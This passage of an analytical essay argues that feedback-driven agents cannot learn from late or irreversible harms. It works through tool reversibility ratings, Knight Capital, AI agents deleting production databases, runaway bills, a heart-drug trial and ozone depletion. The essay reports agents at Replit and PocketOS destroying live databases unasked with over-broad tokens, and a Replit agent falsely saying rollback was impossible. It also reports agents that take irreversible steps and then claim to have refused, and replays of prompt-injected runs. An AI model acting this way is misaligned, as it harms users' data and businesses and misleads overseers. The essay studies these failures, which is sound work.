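
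A small trial changes the example a great deal. Suppose a company first tries the action on a tenth of its customers, the trial shows for certain which case holds, and the company then extends a successful action to everyone else at 95 percent of the gain. The expected value is

0.9 × (1 + 8.55) − 0.1 × 0.1L = 8.595 − 0.01L.

When L is 200, acting on everyone at once loses 11 on average, while running a trial first gains about 6.6. The trial remains worthwhile until L is nearly 860.

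A small trial can miss a real harm. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of adoption, so a trial on a tenth of customers would miss a real harm nine times out of ten. Hearing no complaints would then lower the probability of harm only from 10 percent to 9.1 percent, far too little to justify going ahead if L is 200. A trial needs close measurement and often a long time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed, however many people use the technology. They show that a cap on how fast a developer can scale up, adjusted as evidence comes in, gives the best worst-case result for a regulator who doesn't know how the developer learns or exactly what it wants.

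In *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature*, Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion for a single investor who learns faster by investing more. Under certain conditions on how quickly learning speeds up, the best strategy is to invest in steps, adding money only when confidence in the project reaches a new high.

Some actions, though, cannot be tried on a small scale. A company cannot test the effects of revealing a trade secret by publishing a tenth of it. Even when a small trial is possible, it reduces the number of people harmed but not the severity of the harm to each person.

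### Rating 536 tools by reversibility

An agent needs some idea of which actions it could undo before it can decide whether to wait, run a trial or go ahead. Waghmare and Sufi tried to supply this information in advance with a five-level scale, Reversibility Classes, and a draft registry, both published in November 2026. The registry rates 536 tools from 20 packages built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside software.

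| Class | Meaning | Tools | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | 333 | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | A full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | 31 | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | 18 | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
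| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | 115 | Never act alone |

The scale treats unknown tools as R4. The counts measure what tools could do, not how often agents take irreversible actions.

MCP lets the maker of a tool attach hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi could compare these hints with their own ratings for 481 tools. The two differed for 118, and neither is known to be correct. The hints were more cautious for 85 tools and less cautious for 33. If a system asked for permission for tools rated R2 or higher, using the hints instead of the registry would let through 20 tools that the registry would stop, and stop 41 that the registry would let through.

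Sufi, one of the scale's two authors, also reviewed 150 tools with the help of an AI system that proposed most of the answers. Of the 148 ratings Sufi gave, only 75 matched the registry, and 67 of the other 73 were more severe. Sufi confirmed the registry's ratings for 58 of the 68 tools at the ends of the scale (R0 and R4), but for only 17 of the 80 in the three classes between them. Sufi agreed with just one of the registry's 31 "restorable" ratings. Since the review was neither blind nor independent, it can't show which rating was right. Some of the disagreement arose because Sufi counted possible side effects that the registry had left out, such as a notification that somebody might see. But since one of the scale's own authors rejected nearly all of the "restorable" labels, an agent shouldn't rely on them to act without asking.

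Waghmare and Sufi also tested a guard, a program that uses the ratings to decide when an agent must ask for permission. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. In 29 runs, they could match a successful attack to a particular action. The guard would have required permission before all 29 of these actions, compared with 18 for a simple rule that requires permission for any action that changes something. All 11 extra cases came from treating web visits as a possible way to leak data, and when the researchers treated those visits as ordinary reading, the guard did no better than the simple rule. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have required permission 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times. Because this was a replay, nobody was asked for permission, so the results can't show whether people would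 have refused the right actions.

### Whether an agent can know

These results suggest that an agent can often recognise the extreme cases, such as reading a file or publishing a secret. It is much harder to know that a change is restorable, because that depends on facts that a tool's name does not reveal. The registry rated saving a change in Git, a system that tracks versions of software, as restorable. When Waghmare and Sufi tried the documented undo, it worked in ordinary cases but lost information if the user was halfway through merging two versions. They also closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost text from a richer editor. So when an agent closes a tab, whether the user's draft survives depends on the browser and the web page.

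Shaik and Venkataraman's software can check whether a robot in a simulation is able to recover. It saves the state of the simulated world, searches for a route back to the starting conditions, and then restores the saved state to undo any effects of the search. An agent in the real world can't do this, because it would have to act first and then look for a way back. The researchers also showed images from the simulations to Qwen2-VL, a model that handles pictures and text, and asked it whether the robot could recover. It scored 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple detector trained on the model's internal signals scored above 0.95, so those signals contained the relevant information, but such detectors failed on a different family of tasks. An agent might therefore learn to recognise the kinds of irreversible mistakes it has seen many times and still miss a new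 kind.

The agent also needs this knowledge before it acts. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, found that some agents take an irreversible step and then claim to have refused. Even a correct warning can come too late. In one of Shaik and Venkataraman's tests, a cube was already sliding towards the edge of a table, and the robot arm could not reach round to block it. Their detector predicted the fall with a score of about 0.98, but the cube still fell in 95 percent of runs, as often as it did without the detector.

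## Fast financial and data losses

Software can move money or delete files thousands of times before a person understands the first alert. The loss may therefore be complete while somebody is still noticing the effect or looking for its cause, the second and third steps of the correction.

The loss also depends on how much the agent can reach. If an agent loses r dollars a second, people need T seconds to stop it, and it has access to M dollars, the loss is

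min(rT, M).

An agent that loses $1,000 a second would empty a $100,000 account in 100 seconds. Cutting the response time from an hour to ten minutes would save nothing, while cutting it to one minute would save $40,000. Faster detection helps only if it brings the response time T below M/r, which is 100 seconds here. The same applies to files. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged deletion by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at about 466 files a second. A developer who checked after two minutes would have been too late to save any of them.

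### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unwanted trading. The cause was software that followed fixed rules rather than learning from experience, so there was no reward to correct. The case is still useful because the settlement order from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, describes each step in detail (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

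Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. It updated SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. Power Peg had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was full. Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 but never retested Power Peg, so nobody knew that it would no longer stop.

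When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth kept sending orders to the market for customers whose orders it had already filled. From 212 customer orders, SMARS produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 trades a second, covering over 397 million shares. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares that it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own. Part of the loss was committed harm, because Knight still had to close these positions after it stopped the orders.

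Knight had received warnings. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The first email arrived about 89 minutes before the market opened at 9:30, roughly twice as long as the failure lasted. But Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders, and the account held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight noticed the problem almost at once but lost the money because finding the cause took much longer.

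One of the first attempts at a fix spread the fault. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and new orders then activated the old Power Peg code on those servers too. OpenAI limited the damage from GPT-4o's flattery by restoring an earlier version, but at Knight the earlier version contained the fault. Quickly restoring an old system is safe only if somebody knows that the old system is sound.

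Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to produce real price quotes. It fixed that system but did not broadly examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised Knight for making changes that would only stop the same problem from happening again. The next error came from a different system and cost about 60 times as much. Any scheme that relies on trial and error faces this difficulty, because a sensible correction to one error may not prevent a larger one elsewhere.

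### What Replit's agent said about recovery

In July 2025, an AI agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live database from a project run by the software investor Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent later called this a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said it had "panicked", SFist (2025) reported. When prompted, it also rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware. A model's later explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, and the agent's account of the damage was wrong in an important respect.

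The agent told Lemkin that rolling the database back to an earlier version was impossible because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data. Lemkin reported both the deletion and the successful rollback on 18 July, in posts that LatestLY reproduced. Fortune (2025) described the recovery as manual and reported that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the available options.

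Lemkin's lasting loss seems to have been mostly time, for which Replit offered a refund. But if Lemkin had believed the agent and given up, the data could have been lost permanently, especially on a service that keeps old versions for a limited time. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate live databases from those used in development, improve rollback, and add a planning-only mode for the agent. These changes protect users from another deletion without requiring the agent to behave better.

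### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

A deletion in April 2026 had much wider effects. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies and similar businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, recounted in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the company was using Cursor's coding agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 when the agent deleted the live database and its backups with a single command, in nine seconds. PocketOS told Railway, which hosted the data, within ten minutes, but the newest backup it could find was three months old.

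The agent had been trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials, and nobody had asked it to delete anything, according to an admission it wrote afterwards (quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*). According to Railway's own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), the agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's computer. The token gave it the widest access that Railway offers. Users who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the agent used an older route that deleted the database immediately and had no undo.

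Tom's Hardware reported that Railway at first indicated it couldn't recover the data. The command had also made the backups disappear from the customer's screen. But Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site and later restored the database. Abdelwahab writes that the customer got all its data back.

The disruption still lasted more than 30 hours and effectively halted business for some of PocketOS's clients, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Part of the loss fell on rental companies that had neither chosen the agent nor given it access. Crane understandably blamed Railway more than Cursor, but someone had also stored a very powerful token where the agent could find it.

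Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours on every route. Previously, there were nine seconds to stop this kind of deletion. With the delay, PocketOS's warning, which came within ten minutes, would easily have been in time.

Early reports of a loss can also be wrong about its cause. In October 2026, news stories blamed a rogue AI agent for deleting the edited footage of a Swedish reality series. The broadcaster, TV4, denied this, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup, and that it had to edit the whole season again and postpone the premiere to 2027. A scheme that changed an agent's reward after the first complaint would have corrected an agent for something it hadn't done.

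### Bills and payments

Agents can also lose money by spending it. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security company Mandiant. A financial company's agent was reconciling errors in the company's accounts when it came across a corrupted blank value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to repair the problem. It made more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour, at an average of roughly $3.30 each, and disrupted live transactions. Nobody had attacked the agent. As at Knight, an attempt to fix a small error did much of the damage, but here the agent made the attempt.

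In February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on the social network X but sent everything it had, about $250,000 by its own account. An OpenAI employee had built the bot, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes", according to Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026). The bot made the error within three days of going live. Usually no bank can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer, so recovering the money depends mainly on the recipient's goodwill.

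Spending can also go wrong slowly. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* that Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million on AI coding work and didn't notice for nearly five months. Cross (2026) describes a much smaller case in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*. An agent meant to scan a hobbyists' computer network rented five large servers for a job that a machine costing $5 to $10 a month could have done.

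| Case | Loss | How long it took | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | Under an hour | The financial company |
| Lobstar Wilde | About $250,000 | One transfer | The bot's owner |
| Network scanner | $6,531, which Amazon cut to $1,894 | 24 hours | The operator, who asked for donations |
| Amazon's coding work | $1.8 million | Nearly five months | Amazon |

Amazon lost roughly $500 an hour, about a hundredth of the accounting agent's rate, but its total loss was 36 times as large. Noticing the problem after one month would have saved it around $1.4 million, if it spent the money at a steady rate. Lobstar Wilde lost everything in one payment, so noticing sooner would have saved nothing.

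### When repayment works

Many of these losses can be compensated, because repaying lost money makes up for the loss, apart from the delay. Amazon cancelled 71 percent of the network scanner's bill, and customers of Replit and Railway recovered their data. Stock exchanges can cancel clearly mistaken trades, but generally only when the price was far from the market price.

Financial losses also suit Silver and Sutton's proposal better than most harms do, because a bill is a real-world measurement of the loss and arrives fairly soon. An experiential agent with the company's costs in its reward would get a clear signal that making 15,000 requests to repair one record was a mistake. The signal would come after the company had spent the money, but a firm that can afford to lose $50,000 once may reasonably accept that loss to get an agent that doesn't repeat the mistake.

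This works less well if the responsible company can't pay. Suppose a startup has $3 million and its agent sends $12 million of customers' money to the wrong accounts. If nobody can recover the payments and the startup has no insurance, customers can get back at most a quarter of that money, even if they all win in court. Knight's losses pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and its parent company merged with another trading firm 11 months later.

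People may also wrongly assume that someone else has promised to cover the loss. The US investor-protection scheme SIPC covers up to $500,000 per customer when a brokerage fails and assets go missing, but it does not cover an agent's unwanted trades. Finder examined the terms of five platforms that offer AI trading agents, including Robinhood and Coinbase, and found that all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. Robinhood notifies customers of each trade, which helps them notice an unwanted one sooner but does not recover any money.

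Sometimes nobody can find the people who should receive compensation. Knight's orders helped move the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5 percent, and 37 of those by more than 10 percent. As a result, some traders got worse prices and others got better ones. Someone who bought one of these stocks from an ordinary seller that morning may have overpaid without dealing with Knight, and would have had little reason to suspect it.

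Lost data is harder to replace than lost money because a payment does not restore it. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. PocketOS would have had a similar loss if it had been left with only its three-month-old backup. It could perhaps have rebuilt some bookings from emails and payment records, but a change that a customer had made by phone might not have been recorded anywhere else. Even a complete recovery can come too late. Railway restored the reservations, but this did not help a traveller who had gone without a car the day before because the rental desk could not work.

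## Health and environmental damage that shows late

Damage to health or the environment can stay hidden for years, whereas a missing file or an unexpected bill is easy to recognise once somebody looks. Sometimes a measured signal improves while the outcome people care about gets worse, so nobody complains. In other cases the damage comes from something that accumulates, such as a gas in the atmosphere, and it can continue even after a complaint stops the cause.

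### A good score and a worsening outcome

Silver and Sutton's health assistant earns its reward from a user's heart rate, sleep and activity. Suppose a user has a sore hip, and the assistant learns that they walk further and sleep longer after taking ibuprofen. It recommends a daily dose, the reward rises within a week, and the user is pleased. But years of daily ibuprofen can damage the kidneys, and the damage usually causes no symptoms until the kidneys have lost much of their function. Until then, both the measurements and the user's feedback would reinforce the harmful advice.

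Medical researchers use the term *surrogate* for a quick measurement that stands in for a slow outcome. A surrogate can predict the outcome well until somebody tries to change the surrogate itself. For example, heart attack survivors with few extra heartbeats tend to live longer than those with many, but a drug that removes the extra beats won't necessarily lengthen their lives.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

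In the 1980s many doctors thought that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would save lives. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and one of its main pumping chambers may then contract before it has filled with blood. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. US regulators approved one drug that suppressed the extra beats, flecainide, in 1985, though for a more serious rhythm disorder.

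The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the idea on people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Doctors first gave each patient one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) to see whether any suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989 the trial had recruited 2,309 patients, and a drug had worked in 1,727 of them. The researchers then randomly assigned these 1,727, who had all done well on the surrogate, to an active drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which.

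The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) and the final figures, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarised, both cover an average of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths, 1989 report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests, 1989 report | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| All deaths, 1991 report | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

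On the 1989 figures, the two drugs caused about one extra death for every 22 patients who took them. The researchers stopped giving both drugs in April 1989, four years after flecainide's approval.

An agent rewarded for reducing extra heartbeats would have counted these treatments as successes, and user feedback would hardly have corrected it. After a year, 90 percent of the patients on active drugs were alive, compared with 95 percent on placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). Nonfatal problems such as fainting, angina and heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so the survivors had little reason to complain about the drugs. The patients who died could give no feedback, and their doctors would naturally have attributed the deaths to heart disease.

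Drug companies already had records of more than 3,000 patients who had taken the two drugs, but these gave no indication of the danger (Pratt and Moye, 1990, *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*). If the drugs had raised the death rate among those patients as much as they did in the trial, about 140 extra people would have died. The true number may have been much lower, since the patients and the length of treatment may have differed from those in the trial. Even 140 extra deaths are hard to recognise among people with heart disease if nobody knows how many would have died without the drugs. The trial revealed the harm with about a quarter as many treated patients because it had a placebo group.

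*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data from the first half of the 1980s had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in patients with heart disease. But watching patients closely for only their first few days on the drug would probably have missed much of the harm, because the excess deaths continued throughout the trial.

The researchers kept testing moricizine against placebo until August 1991, when they stopped because it also caused excess deaths. Continuing to test was reasonable in a trial meant to find out whether suppressing extra heartbeats helped, but doing the same would be a serious failure for an agent already treating patients. If a complaint about one drug lowers only that drug's score, the agent will move on to the next drug that suppresses extra heartbeats.

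A correction can also be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the trial's result from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence. An agent that learned to avoid flecainide altogether might likewise withhold it from patients who would benefit.

### Three months of sodium bromide

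The drug trial was designed to detect deaths, but most people who follow a chatbot's health advice are not in a trial. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had read about the dangers of table salt, or sodium chloride, and decided to remove the chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Too much bromide causes bromism, a form of poisoning that can produce hallucinations and paranoia.

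He developed acne, tiredness, insomnia, unsteadiness and great thirst, and finally went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had been poisoned, but not by his neighbour. At first he told the staff that he took no medicines or supplements.

His vital signs were normal, so heart rate would probably not have warned a health assistant, though his sleep data might have. The first blood test was also misleading, because the hospital's chloride test reacts to bromide too. It showed too much chloride even though he had been trying to avoid it. Doctors worked out the probable cause with help from poison control specialists. A more specific test later found a bromide level of 1,700 milligrams per litre, which Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* puts at roughly 230 times the normal range.

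The man had hallucinations, tried to escape from the hospital and spent three weeks there. He recovered and was still well two weeks after discharge. The doctors learned that he had consulted ChatGPT only once he was well enough to tell them. If he had died or said nothing, they would have recorded a bromide poisoning with no link to AI.

How much ChatGPT contributed is uncertain. Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the conversation, and they think the advice about swapping chloride for bromide probably concerned other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning. An OpenAI spokesperson told Live Science in 2025 that the company was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. That would be a sensible correction, but the man had probably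 used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4, and OpenAI had newer models by then.

A single case was enough to identify this harm because bromide can be measured in the blood and few people eat it. Most harms have no such marker. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who became delusional while using a chatbot. People also develop delusions without chatbots, and Pierre and colleagues say it is still unclear to what extent cases like hers are new illness rather than existing problems getting worse.

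### Why one complaint cannot reveal a rare harm

One user's complaint shows that something may be wrong, but not whether the agent caused it or how often it happens. A user who has no complaint provides even less information. If a harm strikes each user with probability p, the chance that n users all escape it is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If the true rate of a harm is 3/n, the chance of seeing no cases among n users is about e⁻³, or 5 percent. So when none of n users has come to harm, a rate of up to about 3/n is still plausible, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 300 users with no cases, the true rate could still be 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 users with no cases. In a service with 10 million users, a harm that rare would still affect 1,000 people.

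The rule assumes that somebody would notice every case. Thirty thousand satisfied users of the ibuprofen plan would prove little about its effect on their kidneys unless they had followed it long enough for damage to show and then had blood tests.

It also assumes that the harm never happens for any other reason. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 people have a heart attack each year anyway, and that an agent's advice raises this to 11. Among 30,000 users there would be about 33 heart attacks instead of 30. Chance alone commonly shifts the number by five or six, so nobody could see the difference. The developer would need a comparison group that did not get the advice. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people in each group is

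n ≈ 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

Here p₀ is the rate without the advice (0.001) and p₁ is the rate with it (0.0011). The answer is about 1.6 million people in each group.

No hospital could run such a study, but a company with hundreds of millions of users might, which is an advantage of AI services over ordinary medicine. The company would still have to withhold the advice from a random group and learn who in both groups had heart attacks. It could not learn this from satisfaction ratings or step counts.

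### Damage that builds up in a stock

Silver and Sutton's carbon dioxide reward is based on an accurate measurement, but it is a poor guide to what any one project achieved. Changing the concentration in the air by one part per million takes about 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. A project that removed a million tonnes a year would therefore lower the concentration by about 0.00013 parts per million a year, too little to distinguish from natural variation. The reward also leaves out every other kind of environmental damage.

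Suppose the agent recommends a refrigerant because it saves electricity, and the gas later turns out to destroy ozone. Manufacturers put 10 tonnes of it a year into new refrigerators. Each year 5 percent of the gas in refrigerators leaks out, and 2 percent of the gas in the air breaks down. If pₜ is the amount that manufacturers use in year t, bₜ the amount in refrigerators at the end of that year and aₜ the amount in the air, then

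bₜ = 0.95(bₜ₋₁ + pₜ)

aₜ = 0.98aₜ₋₁ + 0.05(bₜ₋₁ + pₜ).

In this example, each tonne of the gas counts as one unit of damage for every year it is in the air. The first complaint comes at the end of year 20, and manufacturers stop using the gas that day.

| End of year | Gas in refrigerators (tonnes) | Gas in the air (tonnes) | Damage so far (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, when manufacturers stop | 122 | 68 | 560 |
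| 41, when the amount in the air peaks | 42 | 108 | 2,610 |
| 83, when the air is back to its year-20 level | 5 | 68 | 6,430 |

Although the response to the complaint was as fast as possible, the yearly damage keeps rising for 21 years and takes 63 years to fall back to the level that prompted the complaint. A tonne of the gas stays in the air for 50 years on average, so the 200 tonnes will eventually do 10,000 units of damage, about 94 percent of which is committed harm.

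Early detection matters a great deal here because the committed harm grows with every year of production. If the complaint had come after 10 years, the eventual damage would have been 5,000 units, half as much. But only 22 tonnes would have been in the air by then, about a third of the year-20 amount, so the damage would have been harder to notice. Owners could also collect old refrigerators before they leak, which would prevent some of the harm that stopping production does not.

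### The ozone layer

Something similar happened with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers began using them as refrigerants around 1930, partly because they were neither poisonous nor flammable, unlike some of the gases they replaced. Judged by the dangers known at the time, CFCs were a clear improvement.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, release chlorine and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, on 16 September 1987. This was 13 years after the warning but only two years after the report of the Antarctic ozone loss.

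The level of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica did not peak until around 2000. It has since fallen by about a third relative to the level before the ozone hole, according to the UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The official 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica (79 years after the 1987 Montreal Protocol), 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

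Part of the delay comes from old products, as in the refrigerator example. Banned chemicals are still in building insulation and landfills, according to a report by NASA and NOAA, the US space and atmospheric agencies, quoted in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025).

Efforts to correct ozone depletion have worked. The UN's Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Without the Montreal Protocol, the damage would have been far worse. But a recovery in 2066 will not help people who got skin cancer from the extra ultraviolet light.

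The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor reward for an agent trying to repair the ozone layer. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). NOAA (2026) reported that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area in 48 years of monitoring, because unusually strong winds around Antarctica kept the air cold enough for ozone loss over a wider area. It could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 level. An agent rewarded for a small hole would have received a high reward in 2025 and a low one in 2026, although the stock of chemicals had hardly changed, and might then have abandoned a policy that was working.

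### Learning to predict late outcomes

Silver and Sutton expect new methods for estimating value functions from long, still incomplete streams of experience, and these could address much of this problem. If a certain blood result often comes before kidney failure, an agent with a good value function could lower its estimate of the ibuprofen plan's value as soon as that result appeared, without waiting for the user's kidneys to fail. Doctors do something similar when they treat high blood pressure, because trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes.

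The reply is sound in principle, but a value function predicts only what the reward counts. Suppose an agent's daily reward for a patient's heart rhythm is 1 without a drug and 1.1 with it, and γ is 0.999. Without the drug, the discounted total is 1,000. Now suppose that the drug kills 4.6 percent of patients around day 300, which is close to the extra death rate in the arrhythmia trial, and that a patient's rewards stop at death. The total with the drug is

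1.1 × (1,000 − 0.046 × 0.999³⁰⁰ × 1,000) ≈ 1,063.

The agent would choose the drug even if it predicted every death correctly, unless its reward included a large penalty for death.

Even when the reward includes the right outcome, the agent needs examples of that outcome. To learn which early signs precede kidney failure by ten years, a developer needs health records that go back at least ten years. If 1 in 1,000 people in those records had kidney failure, collecting 300 cases would require records from 300,000 people. The records must also include the early sign, such as a kidney test result, which a fitness tracker doesn't measure.

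The data also have to include people who die or drop out. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a six-week trial of lorcainide, another drug for irregular heartbeats, in patients with suspected heart attacks. Among patients who still had heart recordings in the sixth week, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But 9 of the 48 patients assigned to the drug had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was effective against arrhythmia, and noted that they had not designed the study to measure survival. An agent that learned only from the sixth-week recordings would have drawn the same conclusion without knowing about the deaths.

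The hardest requirement to meet is data on the effects of intervening. Before the arrhythmia trial, a value function trained on the records of untreated patients would have learned, correctly, that fewer extra heartbeats went with longer survival. It could then have given a high value to any drug that suppressed the extra beats. Avoiding this error requires records of similar patients who did and did not get the drug, ideally assigned at random. An agent that gives every user the option it currently rates highest will not produce such records by itself.

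Some late harms can be predicted without any past cases. Molina and Rowland used chemistry to predict ozone loss 11 years before anyone reported the ozone hole, and an agent whose world model included the same chemistry might have predicted it too. In the refrigerator example, a developer who knew how long the gas lasted could subtract 50 units from the reward for every tonne when it is manufactured, so the agent would not have to wait for the damage. This seems the most promising form of the reply for environmental harm, but it works only if somebody already suspects that the gas is harmful.

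A model of this kind also needs checking for decades. The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent of production would escape and that production would fall. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that the typical figure is now 3.6 percent and that production has been rising. Use of these raw materials grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, according to the study as quoted in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Reimann and colleagues estimate that the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11.

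Finding such errors requires continued funding for measurements. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery. In November 2026, the treaty's members discussed new stations to monitor the chemicals in regions that have few, mainly in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run the new stations.

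## The mathematics of late feedback and permanent mistakes

Late feedback slows learning but does not prevent it, as long as the learner can recover from every mistake. Learning theorists have proved this for a wide range of problems, and it is probably the best mathematical argument for correcting agents through complaints. The argument fails if a single action can do permanent damage, no matter how quickly the feedback arrives.

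### Delay when every mistake is recoverable

Theorists usually evaluate a learner by its *regret*, the total reward it lost compared with the best course of action in hindsight. If the best option would have earned 700 and the learner earned 650, its regret is 50. By this standard, a learner succeeds if its average regret per decision falls towards zero.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out what happens when results come in late. One of their examples is a website that has to choose adverts for new visitors before it knows whether earlier visitors clicked. When each option has a fixed average payoff, they proved that

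E[Rₙ] ≤ E[Rₙ without delay] + Σ Δᵢ E[Gᵢ].

Here Rₙ is the regret after n decisions, Δᵢ is how much worse option i is on average than the best option, and Gᵢ is the largest number of results for option i outstanding at any one time. Their algorithm stores the results for each option in a queue and passes them to an ordinary learner. When the learner needs a result that has not arrived, the algorithm repeats that option until a result arrives. The delay can therefore add only as many extra uses of a bad option as there are results outstanding.

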